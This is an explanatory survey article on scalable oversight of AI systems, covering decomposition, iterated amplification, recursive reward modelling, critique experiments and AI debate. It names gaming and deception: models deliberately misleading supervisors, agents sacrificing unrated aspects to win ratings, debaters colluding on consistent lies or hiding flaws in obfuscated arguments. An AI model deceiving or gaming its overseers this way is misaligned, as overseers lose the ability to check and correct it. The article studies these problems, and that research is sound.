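# Can scalable oversight extend safety evaluations and fairness audits beyond human competence?

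## What the question is and why it arises

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that researchers hope will let people keep supervising AI systems once the systems outperform them. In decomposition, people split a hard question into smaller ones that they can answer and check. In amplification, a person works with AI assistants that answer subquestions, and a model then learns to imitate the combination. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers first proposed these methods for training AI systems, but they also matter to anyone who must test or audit a system whose output no person can check unaided.

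An evaluator at an AI company might have to judge whether an AI-written research plan is sound. The plan proposes a change in how the company trains its next model and argues, over many pages, that the change will not make the model more likely to deceive its users. The evaluator can confirm that the cited experiments exist and that the arithmetic is right, but she cannot follow the argument that connects them. If she approves the plan, she can do so only because it looks credible, and a bad plan from the same system might have looked just as credible.

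The case is hypothetical but not remote. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its Claude model "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026. Here, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The paper points out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models drive. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was less worried in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He wrote that researchers can still read and understand what their models produce, and he expects this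 to hold for an AI researcher of roughly human ability, because the work is in the researchers' own field. Both may be right, since Selsam's complaint is largely about people who have stopped reading the work, while Leike's claim is about what people could understand if they read it.

### The exchange between ethics and safety

The question arises from two research communities that work largely apart. AI ethics studies fairness, accountability and the harm that systems already do, while AI safety studies highly capable systems, deception and catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than four in five collaborations were between authors from the same community.

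One objection from the safety side is that the usual tools of AI ethics need a person who can judge whether what a system does is acceptable. These tools are benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with an answer key), audits, and impact assessments, which set out in advance whom a system may harm and how. Once the system's work is beyond that person's understanding, the tools still produce reports, but the reports no longer carry much information.

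This is better treated as an argument than as the position of a camp. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, writes that the safety researchers he talks to almost never express annoyance at ethicists' work. They are frustrated that some ethicists insist talk of AI safety is pernicious and should stop. Roytburg and Miller do describe a complaint about ethics work, which they call the scoping argument. The complaint is that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to build into a training pipeline, and it would apply equally to a system simple enough for anyone to check.

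A more closely related objection comes from political theory. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. Citizens have to follow the reasons officials give them, notice when someone uses power arbitrarily, and assess an authority's track record. Rost applies six conditions of good governance to an imagined superintelligent authority and finds structural failures in four. An AI that holds power is very different from a lending model under audit, but one finding carries over as an argument. Checks that used to be independent begin to fail together because they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight. If that is right, combining a benchmark, an audit and an impact assessment adds less protection than it seems to.

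But safety evaluations have the same weakness, as safety researchers themselves have argued. In 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led a team at OpenAI on the control of superhuman AI, wrote that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" (quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*). In his 2026 essay, Leike writes that making training data, reading records of a model's behaviour and measuring progress all currently depend on people understanding the output. Without that understanding, he writes, the work would feel like improving a score on a test that researchers cannot look at and do not fully trust.

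*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "post-comprehension regime" for capability tests, in which people cannot do one or more of the following: reliably write questions hard enough to separate the best models, verify a proposed reference answer, assess a whole answer, or tell a hard question from an ambiguous one. Its evidence comes from mathematics, where benchmarks moved within about five years from grade-school arithmetic to research problems that take experts days. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the same difficulty in the work of the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see something tautological in relying on humans to monitor systems built to improve on human performance.

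Some shortcomings of safety testing come instead from gaps in coverage. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared public benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies of concern under the European Union's AI Act and found no questions on evading human oversight or self-replication. People could begin to fill this gap by writing more tests, so it is not evidence that they have reached the limit of what they can judge.

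The final part of the reply is that scalable oversight would lift the limit for both ethics and safety. In a talk on the safety side, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that AI systems take on harder and harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with them, so people should use AI to help them evaluate. Roytburg and Miller give a reason to think ethics could benefit too. They pair accountability in ethics with scalable oversight in safety because both are attempts at reliable human supervision of complex systems. However, a remedy that works for one may not work for the other, and they do not test the extension to fairness audits.

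Marro and colleagues have built a version of the reply for benchmarks. People judge narrow claims of error that rival models raise, such as whether a counterexample refutes a step in a proof, instead of certifying whole answers. The method suits fields in which a wrong answer leaves a short, checkable sign that it is wrong. Marro and colleagues say that subjective evaluation lacks this structure, which would make the method hard to apply directly to questions of fairness.

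*Law at the Speed of AI* objects that an AI system that monitors other AI systems faces the same risks as the systems it monitors. Finding a problem also does not prevent it. Bodkin and colleagues see progress in limited scenarios but know of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using oversight protocols in production.

### What an evaluation and an audit produce

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities or tendencies. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes capability evaluations as producing evidence of how close a system is to a threshold at which it could enable severe harm. Evaluators get this evidence from proxy tasks because the real tasks are off limits. Instead of letting an amateur try to build a bioweapon with an AI's help, for example, a tester can check whether the AI helps someone pass a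 multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

A decision about release usually depends on the result. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, companies have assumed that an AI that cannot do dangerous things must be safe to release. But *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) notes that tests establish only a lower bound on capability, so a system that fails a test may still be able to do the task under other conditions. The same work cites evidence that a score can change when evaluators replace the judge but keep the same answers.

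A fairness audit involves measuring whether a system treats or affects groups of people unequally and judging whether that is wrong. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, warns against inferring fairness from a single score and asks evaluators to state which criterion they chose and justify it for the setting. The choice matters because some common criteria cannot all be met at once when the groups have different underlying rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats choosing among them as a governance decision. Help with checking facts could improve the measurement without settling whether a measured inequality is wrong.

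### Where the term comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced scalable oversight as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers want a result that a user would be happy with after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A mess hidden under the rug would pass that check, even though the longer inspection would find it.

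The difficulty in 2016 was thus that careful human evaluations were too expensive to use often. Amodei and colleagues wanted to supplement them with frequent checks against an imperfect substitute that the system could learn. They framed this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error but sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts. As a first experiment, they suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts and checking whether the agent still learned nearly as quickly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) summarises the problem as training with sparse human feedback, and calls it narrower than the problem of aligning AI systems with what people want.

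Six years later the term's meaning had changed. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Supervision may consist of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to keep working when the model knows things its supervisors don't or is deliberately misleading them. These supervisors may be unable to recognise a right answer at all, whereas the robot's user could recognise a clean office if given an afternoon.

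Later writers tend to conflate the two problems. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise systems more capable than their evaluators. The difference matters in practice because a method that saves a competent judge time does not make up for a judge's lack of competence. Bodkin and colleagues, who compare the definitions, think the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it, which would make the 2016 problem more urgent, though the 2022 problem is harder.

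### Human feedback and AI feedback

Scalable oversight builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, an existing way of steering models. People read pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the main model until its answers earn high predicted scores. The reward model is a learned substitute of the kind Amodei and colleagues had in mind, and it inherits the raters' blind spots. If raters regularly prefer confident wrong answers, training favours such answers. Leike expects the technique to start failing when tasks become too hard for raters to evaluate. Learning from AI feedback replaces many of the human comparisons with comparisons by a model. In the best-known version, Constitutional AI, people write principles and a model applies them to candidate answers. *Calibrating Conservatism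 for Scalable Oversight* describes these principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. The substitution saves a great deal of human labour, but it does not show that the model's comparisons are right on questions that no person could have judged.

### Four ways a judge can fall short

The judge is the person or weaker AI model whose verdict an oversight method relies on. When a system outperforms its judge, the kind of help the judge needs depends on what the judge lacks.

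The judge may have too little time. Bowman and colleagues deliberately created this condition by giving people five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants could have understood the story but didn't have time to finish it. A programmer with more AI-written code than she has time to review is in a similar position.

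An evaluator can have enough time and skill to judge a system but lack the necessary information, as when a company refuses to give an outside auditor its logs. Many debate experiments create this kind of information gap by letting the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see.

A judge who has all the material and enough time to study it may still lack expertise. For their other task, Bowman and colleagues used exam questions that draw on specialised knowledge. They also borrow an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which people with no clinical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Because somebody does know the answers in such cases, researchers can run sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do. The researchers then use experts or known answers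 to score the result.

The evaluator with the research plan may be worse off than any of these people, because she may be unable to follow the reasoning even with a month, the raw data and a specialist to explain every term. Marro and colleagues give the example of a 50-page proof. Confirming that all of it is valid may be infeasible, even though checking one alleged error is often manageable. Experiments on such cases are hard to design because when no person can follow an answer, researchers need some other source of ground truth to score the verdict.

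People who rely on AI because they are short of time may end up short of expertise too. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging.

Evidence about one of these handicaps may not apply to another. If a judge reaches the right answer because a debater quotes the decisive line from a hidden text, the debate has made up for missing information. We learn little from this about whether debate would help a judge who had the whole text but could not see why that line was decisive. The kind of task also matters. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds good results for step-by-step supervision in mathematics, where people can verify the answers to single steps, but notes that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such answers. Leike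 reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 applying scalable oversight to hard tasks without clear-cut answers and made little progress. He does not know why, but his best guess is that the tasks of this kind for which the team had reliable labels do not benefit from reasoning, so the techniques had nothing to add.

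## Splitting a hard question into parts people can check

The evaluator who cannot follow a whole research plan may still be able to follow pieces of it. She could ask what the proposed change alters, whether each cited experiment measured deception or something easier to measure, and whether the new training could reward deception in a way the plan overlooks. If one of these questions is still too hard, she can split it again. This process, called decomposition, produces a tree with the original question at the top, subquestions below it, and questions that somebody can answer directly at the bottom.

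Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, give the example of a research report on climate change interventions. The request leads to a list of promising interventions, and then to narrower questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. At each level, someone combines the answers to the narrower questions into an answer to the broader one. A person can check each step by looking only at the question, the answers to its subquestions, and the response built from them, without keeping the whole report in mind. This works only if the splitting loses nothing important and mistakes in the narrower answers don't ruin the final report.

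### Iterated amplification

A tree with hundreds of questions needs hundreds of answers, which is slow work for people. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed that a model should supply the answers and then learn from the result. Their method, iterated amplification, involves a person, H, and a model, X, whose answers are random at the start. They write Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of the person and several copies of the model. Four processes run at the same time:

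1. The person receives a question and writes a subquestion, which a copy of X answers. She does this a fixed number of times and then answers the original question in the light of the replies. The system records every step.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions she asks and how she combines the replies.
3. H′ takes her place and, together with copies of X, answers a much larger number of questions.
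4. X learns to give directly the answers that this team reached together.

Early on, X's replies are useless, so the person can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. X learns to copy those answers. It can then help her competently with simple subquestions, so together they can answer slightly harder questions. X learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. If she asks five subquestions each time, X first approximates one person, then a person with five assistants, then a person whose five assistants each have five of their own. Christiano and colleagues describe the ideal result as an approximation of an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

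X is trained without an outside score for what counts as a good answer. The person sets the standard entirely through how they choose subquestions and weigh the replies. In the paper's example of comparing two transit system designs, this includes value judgments about which benefits count and which risks are acceptable. After training, X answers in one go, without the tree of subquestions, and may use a procedure quite unlike the one that produced its training data. This is efficient, but an auditor has no intermediate steps to inspect.

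The 2018 experiments used five small computational problems. In one, X received a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and had to compute where an item ends up after many shuffles. A question about 40 shuffles splits into two questions about 20, the second starting where the first ended. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. A hand-written program did the splitting instead of a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

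### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* applies a similar idea to evaluation. The user first trains an agent on a task she can judge unaided. That agent then helps her judge a second, more capable agent, which helps her judge a third, and so on. In the paper's example, the agent in training writes a fantasy novel, and reading and rating whole novels would take the user too long. She first trains assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, which are all easier than writing a novel. She then uses their reports to rate the novel.

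In the 2018 version of amplification, X imitates the team's answer, so the team has to be able to produce a good one. In recursive reward modelling, the team only has to recognise good work. The agent tries to earn a high rating and may find something that neither the user nor her assistants could have written. The method therefore depends on evaluation being easier than production. The recursive reward modelling paper notes that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as giving it, unless the agent must also explain its answer. The two methods are otherwise similar. The paper calls recursive reward modelling an instance of iterated amplification, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that many applications of amplification would use a learned reward instead of imitation.

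Training for high ratings makes gaps in the tree more dangerous. A team that overlooks something when answering a question gives a somewhat worse answer, but if it overlooks something when rating an agent, the agent can sacrifice that aspect to do better on the others. The paper therefore requires the split to cover every aspect of the task, and suggests that one agent propose a split while another looks for omissions. It leaves open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

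### How errors grow

Suppose a question splits into five subquestions, each of those into five, and each of those into five again, giving 125 questions at the bottom. If every answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance that all 125 are right is 0.99^125, or about 28%. The 31 steps that combine answers can also go wrong, and if they have the same error rate, the chance that everything is right falls to about 21%.

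If mistakes are independent, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance that all 125 majority answers are right from 28% to about 96%. At least two of the three answers to a question are then wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If the three answers always go wrong together, the chance that all 125 are right stays at 28%. If half of the errors are shared, it is about 53%.

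This arithmetic applies only if a single wrong answer at the bottom makes the one at the top wrong. One invalid step does invalidate a proof, but a report on climate policy can still reach sound conclusions despite a wrong figure about food waste.

Voting can work extremely well on a suitable task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system called MAKER solved a disk-moving puzzle of over a million steps without a mistake. It treated each step as a separate task and, as *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) explains, collected answers until one led by a set number of votes. The errors were independent enough for voting to remove them. The puzzle is close to an ideal case because it splits cleanly into steps, each with a definite right answer.

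Models share more of their errors on questions that are easy to misunderstand in a particular way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which model that was.

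More capable models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Adding voters helps only up to a point when their votes are correlated. Let p be the chance that each of N voters is right and ρ the average correlation between them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). As N grows, this variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ, which is zero when the votes are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of voters provide no more information than two independent ones.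 Choosing different kinds of model helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), panels that mixed leading commercial models with openly available ones provided the most independent information.

Iterated amplification is weak here because all the helpers are copies of one model. H′ also imitates a particular person, so any systematic error she makes can recur at every point in the tree.

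Extra checks have another drawback, which Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out mathematically in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. If a reviewer rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, each further check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. It also leaves her less effort for each check. Splitting is worthwhile when the small checks are so much easier that she makes fewer mistakes overall. In their example of multiplying two matrices, five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while repeating the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. They had to assume how demanding each check is for a person, and their simulations involved no people.

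### Experiments with people

The research organisation Ought studied whether people who each see only a small part of a problem can solve it together, an approach it called factored cognition. In its trial (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims and supporting quotations, and another expert added quotations meant to rebut it. Judges who had not seen the review each assessed one step without seeing the other steps. The method accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

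Ought analysed 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With one level of quotations the method classified 65% of claims correctly, and with an added level of subclaims 69%. At the deeper level it accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. These figures are optimistic because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments separately for each depth, after seeing the data. Under three other settings, accuracy for the deeper trees was 67%, 59% and 55%. The trial showed that people can catch some bad arguments this way. But judges disagreed widely about single steps, and Ought could not tell whether the second level improved on the first, although the method can scale only if deeper trees work better.

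Wu and colleagues used a task that is much easier to split, summarising novels. They cut each novel into passages, had a version of GPT-3 summarise each passage, then had it summarise the joined summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the book. Workers compared pairs of summaries from individual steps, and the model learned from their preferences. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given at that step, so they didn't have to read the books. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting training data from people who had read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

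For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than the human ones. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. Its whole-book summaries also scored lower than those at any single level of the tree, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating on the way up. Training on the entire tree worked no better than training on its first branch. These workers lacked time, one of the handicaps described earlier, but they could all have understood the novels, so the experiment is weak evidence about a judge who lacks expertise.

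A person can also hand over just one part of an evaluation to a model, the search for flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to write critiques of summaries and showed eight at a time to workers who were looking for flaws. These workers found about 50% more flaws than those without help. Because people might accept bad criticisms, Saunders and colleagues also used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Workers with critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without. The share of workers' criticisms that the writers considered valid barely changed (71% and 73%), so the workers with critiques did not find more flaws merely by being less selective.

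Even with help, workers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The model's critiques also did not always identify flaws that the model could detect. Saunders and colleagues compared its ability to tell good answers from bad ones with its ability to point out what was wrong, and found no clear sign that the gap closed as models grew. If a model rates an answer as bad without identifying the fault, a human judge has nothing to check.

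### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is also too hard to assess, a person might assess a critique of it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each level is easier than the one below. At the first level, a person writes a critique comparing two answers to a question. At the next level, a person compares two of those critiques, and so on. At every level the person also answers the original question, so the result can be scored. The structure resembles debate, which follows one branch of the tree of arguments instead of solving every subproblem.

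Wen and colleagues recruited 32 graduates and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Accuracy rose with each level of critique. In mathematics, it was 66% for direct answers, 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. A critique of critiques draws on the work of five people, who could vote instead, so the table compares it with the better of two votes that take about the same effort, one among direct answers and one among critiques.

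| Task | Critique of critiques | Best equal-effort vote |
|---|---|---|
| English reading | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service test | 85.9% | 84.9% |

One question in 64 is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so outside mathematics the advantage over voting is at most about one question. Much of the improvement between levels seems to come from having more people look at each question. A third level, which Wen and colleagues tried on two of the tasks, did somewhat better against voting, beating it by about four points in English and two and a half in mathematics.

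The same people then judged AI answers and critiques on harder questions, where the AI outperformed them. This is closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for, and the first critique level helped considerably. On hard mathematics, people answered 44% of questions correctly on their own and 69% when they compared two answers from the larger of two AI models, which itself scored 63%. Further levels were less reliable. Going from the second level to the third lowered people's accuracy in three of the four combinations of task and model and raised it in one.

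AI models did worse as critics of their own work, and in most cases their critiques hardly improved on their first answers. One model that Wen and colleagues tested was right 98% of the time when both answers it was given were correct, but only about 1% of the time when both were wrong. In effect, it passed on whatever the level below agreed on, so shared errors survived, as they can in a vote. These were small models from 2024, and current models may be much better critics.

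### Judgments that may not split

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that decomposition may be fundamentally limiting, because it assumes that people or models can complete the parts separately. In a mystery novel, an early detail may become important only at the end. Resentment between two characters may build through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal.

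The same thing happened in Ought's trial with texts of about a page. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Remarks scattered through the review showed that the characters were adults, but no short quotation did, so the rebutter had little to quote against the claim. Another review spent a whole paragraph making a film sound good, though no single sentence said it was.

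Tacit knowledge is also hard to split into subquestions. An experienced researcher may sense that an experiment is weak before she can say why, and until she can, she can't write a subquestion about the reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a case similar to that of the evaluator with the research plan. To decide whether a new AI agent is secretly scheming, someone has to judge how relevant an experiment on a different model is. Splitting the assessment raises this question but doesn't answer it. Experts may disagree about the answer, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment.

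According to the same paper, an imperfect split still helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, although how far this holds for alignment research is an open question. Christiano and colleagues go further and argue that the team only has to do better than a single copy of the model, because a 10% improvement is enough to learn from and the next cycle can build on it. They add that the trained model can treat the problem as a whole even if its training data came from separate parts, and that human organisations regularly outperform individuals.

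This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that splitting is inefficient. It is a weaker answer to cases such as the *Pride and Prejudice* passage, where the part lacks the necessary information and the team's answer may be no better than a guess. It is also an argument about training, whereas an evaluator who must approve or reject one research plan needs a verdict she can rely on, and one 10% better than her own may not be good enough. The comparison with organisations is loose, because colleagues can talk to each other and share years of background, while Ought's judges saw only a claim and a few quotations.

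*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* assumes that a model can learn a vague concept from examples without anyone defining it, as image classifiers learned to tell cats from dogs. An expert with tacit knowledge could then label cases without breaking her judgment into parts. This requires enough cases in which her judgment is right, which are hardest to find where the system already outperforms her.

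Better splitting may remove some of the failures. Ought wanted to use larger trees and to allow explanations as well as quotations in rebuttals. Wu and colleagues suggested that a model could learn where to split a text. Neither group tested its proposal. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists an open problem about which tasks people can usefully split and how to do so without losing the purpose of the oversight.

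*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the work by expertise instead of splitting the task. Each specialist rules out the answers she knows are wrong in her own field. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may be certain that the heart is not the cause. Such labels carry less information than a correct answer, but no one has to understand the whole problem to give them. The approach needs a list of possible answers and, for each wrong one, someone competent to exclude it. A multiple-choice question in medicine can meet those conditions more easily than a research plan whose main flaw nobody has thought of.

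## Debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge

An evaluator who splits a research plan into smaller questions can miss a flaw because she never asks about the part that contains it. In a debate, a second AI system searches for flaws and wins by finding one that the first system cannot explain away. The evaluator then has to judge only the point on which the two systems end up disagreeing.

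In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate before a weaker judge. As with critiques of critiques, an objection may be flawed, and so may the reply to it. The two systems keep exchanging objections and replies until they reach a point a person can judge.

### How the game works

Irving and colleagues call the debaters Alice and Bob. They can be two copies of one model, so that neither is much stronger than the other. A debate has four stages:

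1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.

The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate ends only when one debater accepts that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway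 through. If she abandons Alaska, Bob wins, because Bali was a good enough objection to it.

This rule keeps the debate short. A full answer would compare every destination on every point, but each debater follows only the line of argument it rates most likely to win. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur cannot evaluate the moves of two professionals, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner probably played better.

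The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say is an empirical question in any given setting. If the claim is true, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. Nobody has a definition of honesty that could be used to reward both debaters for being honest, and trying to reward them that way could let them agree on a consistent set of lies.

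Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of digits from six pixels and 48.2% from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, it picked the right side 88.9% of the time with six and 85.2% with four. In these debates, the lying debater had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The judge in this experiment lacked information rather than expertise, and the debaters could select pixels misleadingly but could not fake them.

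### A dispute over 1,024 numbers

A debate can be much shorter than the work it checks. For example, suppose a list contains 1,024 numbers that add up to 51,200, and Alice claims the total is 51,700. The judge can look up any number on the list but has no time to add them all.

Alice must first give a total for each half of the list. She gives 25,600 for the first 512 numbers and 26,100 for the rest. The judge confirms that these add up to 51,700, so if her overall total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. Bob has added up both halves and knows that the second comes to 25,600, so he disputes that one. Alice must then split those 512 numbers into two groups of 256 and give a total for each, and Bob again picks a wrong one.

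After the list has been halved ten times, one number is left. Alice has had to claim that it is 550, but the judge looks it up and finds 50. The judge has done ten small additions and checked one number. A list of about a million numbers would take only ten more rounds.

If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob could not have won. Whichever half he disputed, her subtotal would have been right, and the last number would have matched the list. Her loss shows that she said something false, but not necessarily that her total was wrong, because she would also lose if she gave the right total and then made a mistake in a subtotal. The judge can draw a conclusion about the total only by assuming that both debaters played well.

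The example also needs a list that both sides accept. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues prove a general result about a version of the game in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual mathematical approximation of what a computer can do in a reasonable time.

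On its own, the program can answer only the questions it can work out for itself, which form the class P. If Alice may make one statement, the program can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them, which form the class NP. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement to which he has no good answer. With more turns, she needs a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement such that, whatever he replies to that, and so on, the judge finally sides with her. In symbols, with *q* for the question, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the statements, and *H* for the judge, she needs

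∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

The theorem allows the number of turns in a debate to grow polynomially with the length of the question. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in such a debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting the prime numbers below 2^*n*. Checking every candidate separately would take 2^*n* checks, but the halving method takes about *n* rounds and one check. For *n* = 100, that is about 100 rounds and one check instead of about 10³⁰ checks.

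The proof takes only a few lines because computer scientists already knew how to express every PSPACE problem as a game of this kind. It relies on several assumptions:

- The judge applies its rule without error, and somebody has chosen the rule to suit the problem.
- Both debaters play perfectly, however much computing this takes.
- The debaters' interests are completely opposed, so they never collude.
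- The question has a definite answer that the judge's rule and the debaters' moves determine.

Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. The result shows that a weak judge does not in itself limit what debate can establish. But a human judging a research plan decides in her own way, which nobody chose to suit the question.

Iterated amplification can in theory handle a similar range of problems to debate, because mathematicians can define PSPACE either through long games between opponents or through questions that split repeatedly into subquestions. Debate has an advantage when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to find the right one. In basic amplification, a person or a model that imitates her has to think of the question that exposes a mistake. In debate, the opposing AI looks for that question, and it may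 be far better at this than she is.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the dispute over the list, Bob could always tell which half was wrong, but a debater with limited computing power may not be able to. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this had become a serious problem in debates they ran between people.

They had already dealt with some simpler tricks, such as using an ambiguous word early on and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy, cross-examination, lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that made the ambiguous statement. The copy does not know how the debate continued, so it can't tell which meaning will be convenient. They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither the honest debater nor the judge can locate.

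Suppose Alice presents a 100-step proof whose conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one step is wrong. Each step takes a great deal of work to settle. Bob knows from a different line of reasoning that the conclusion is false, but he cannot tell which step is wrong. The most he can honestly say is that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one.

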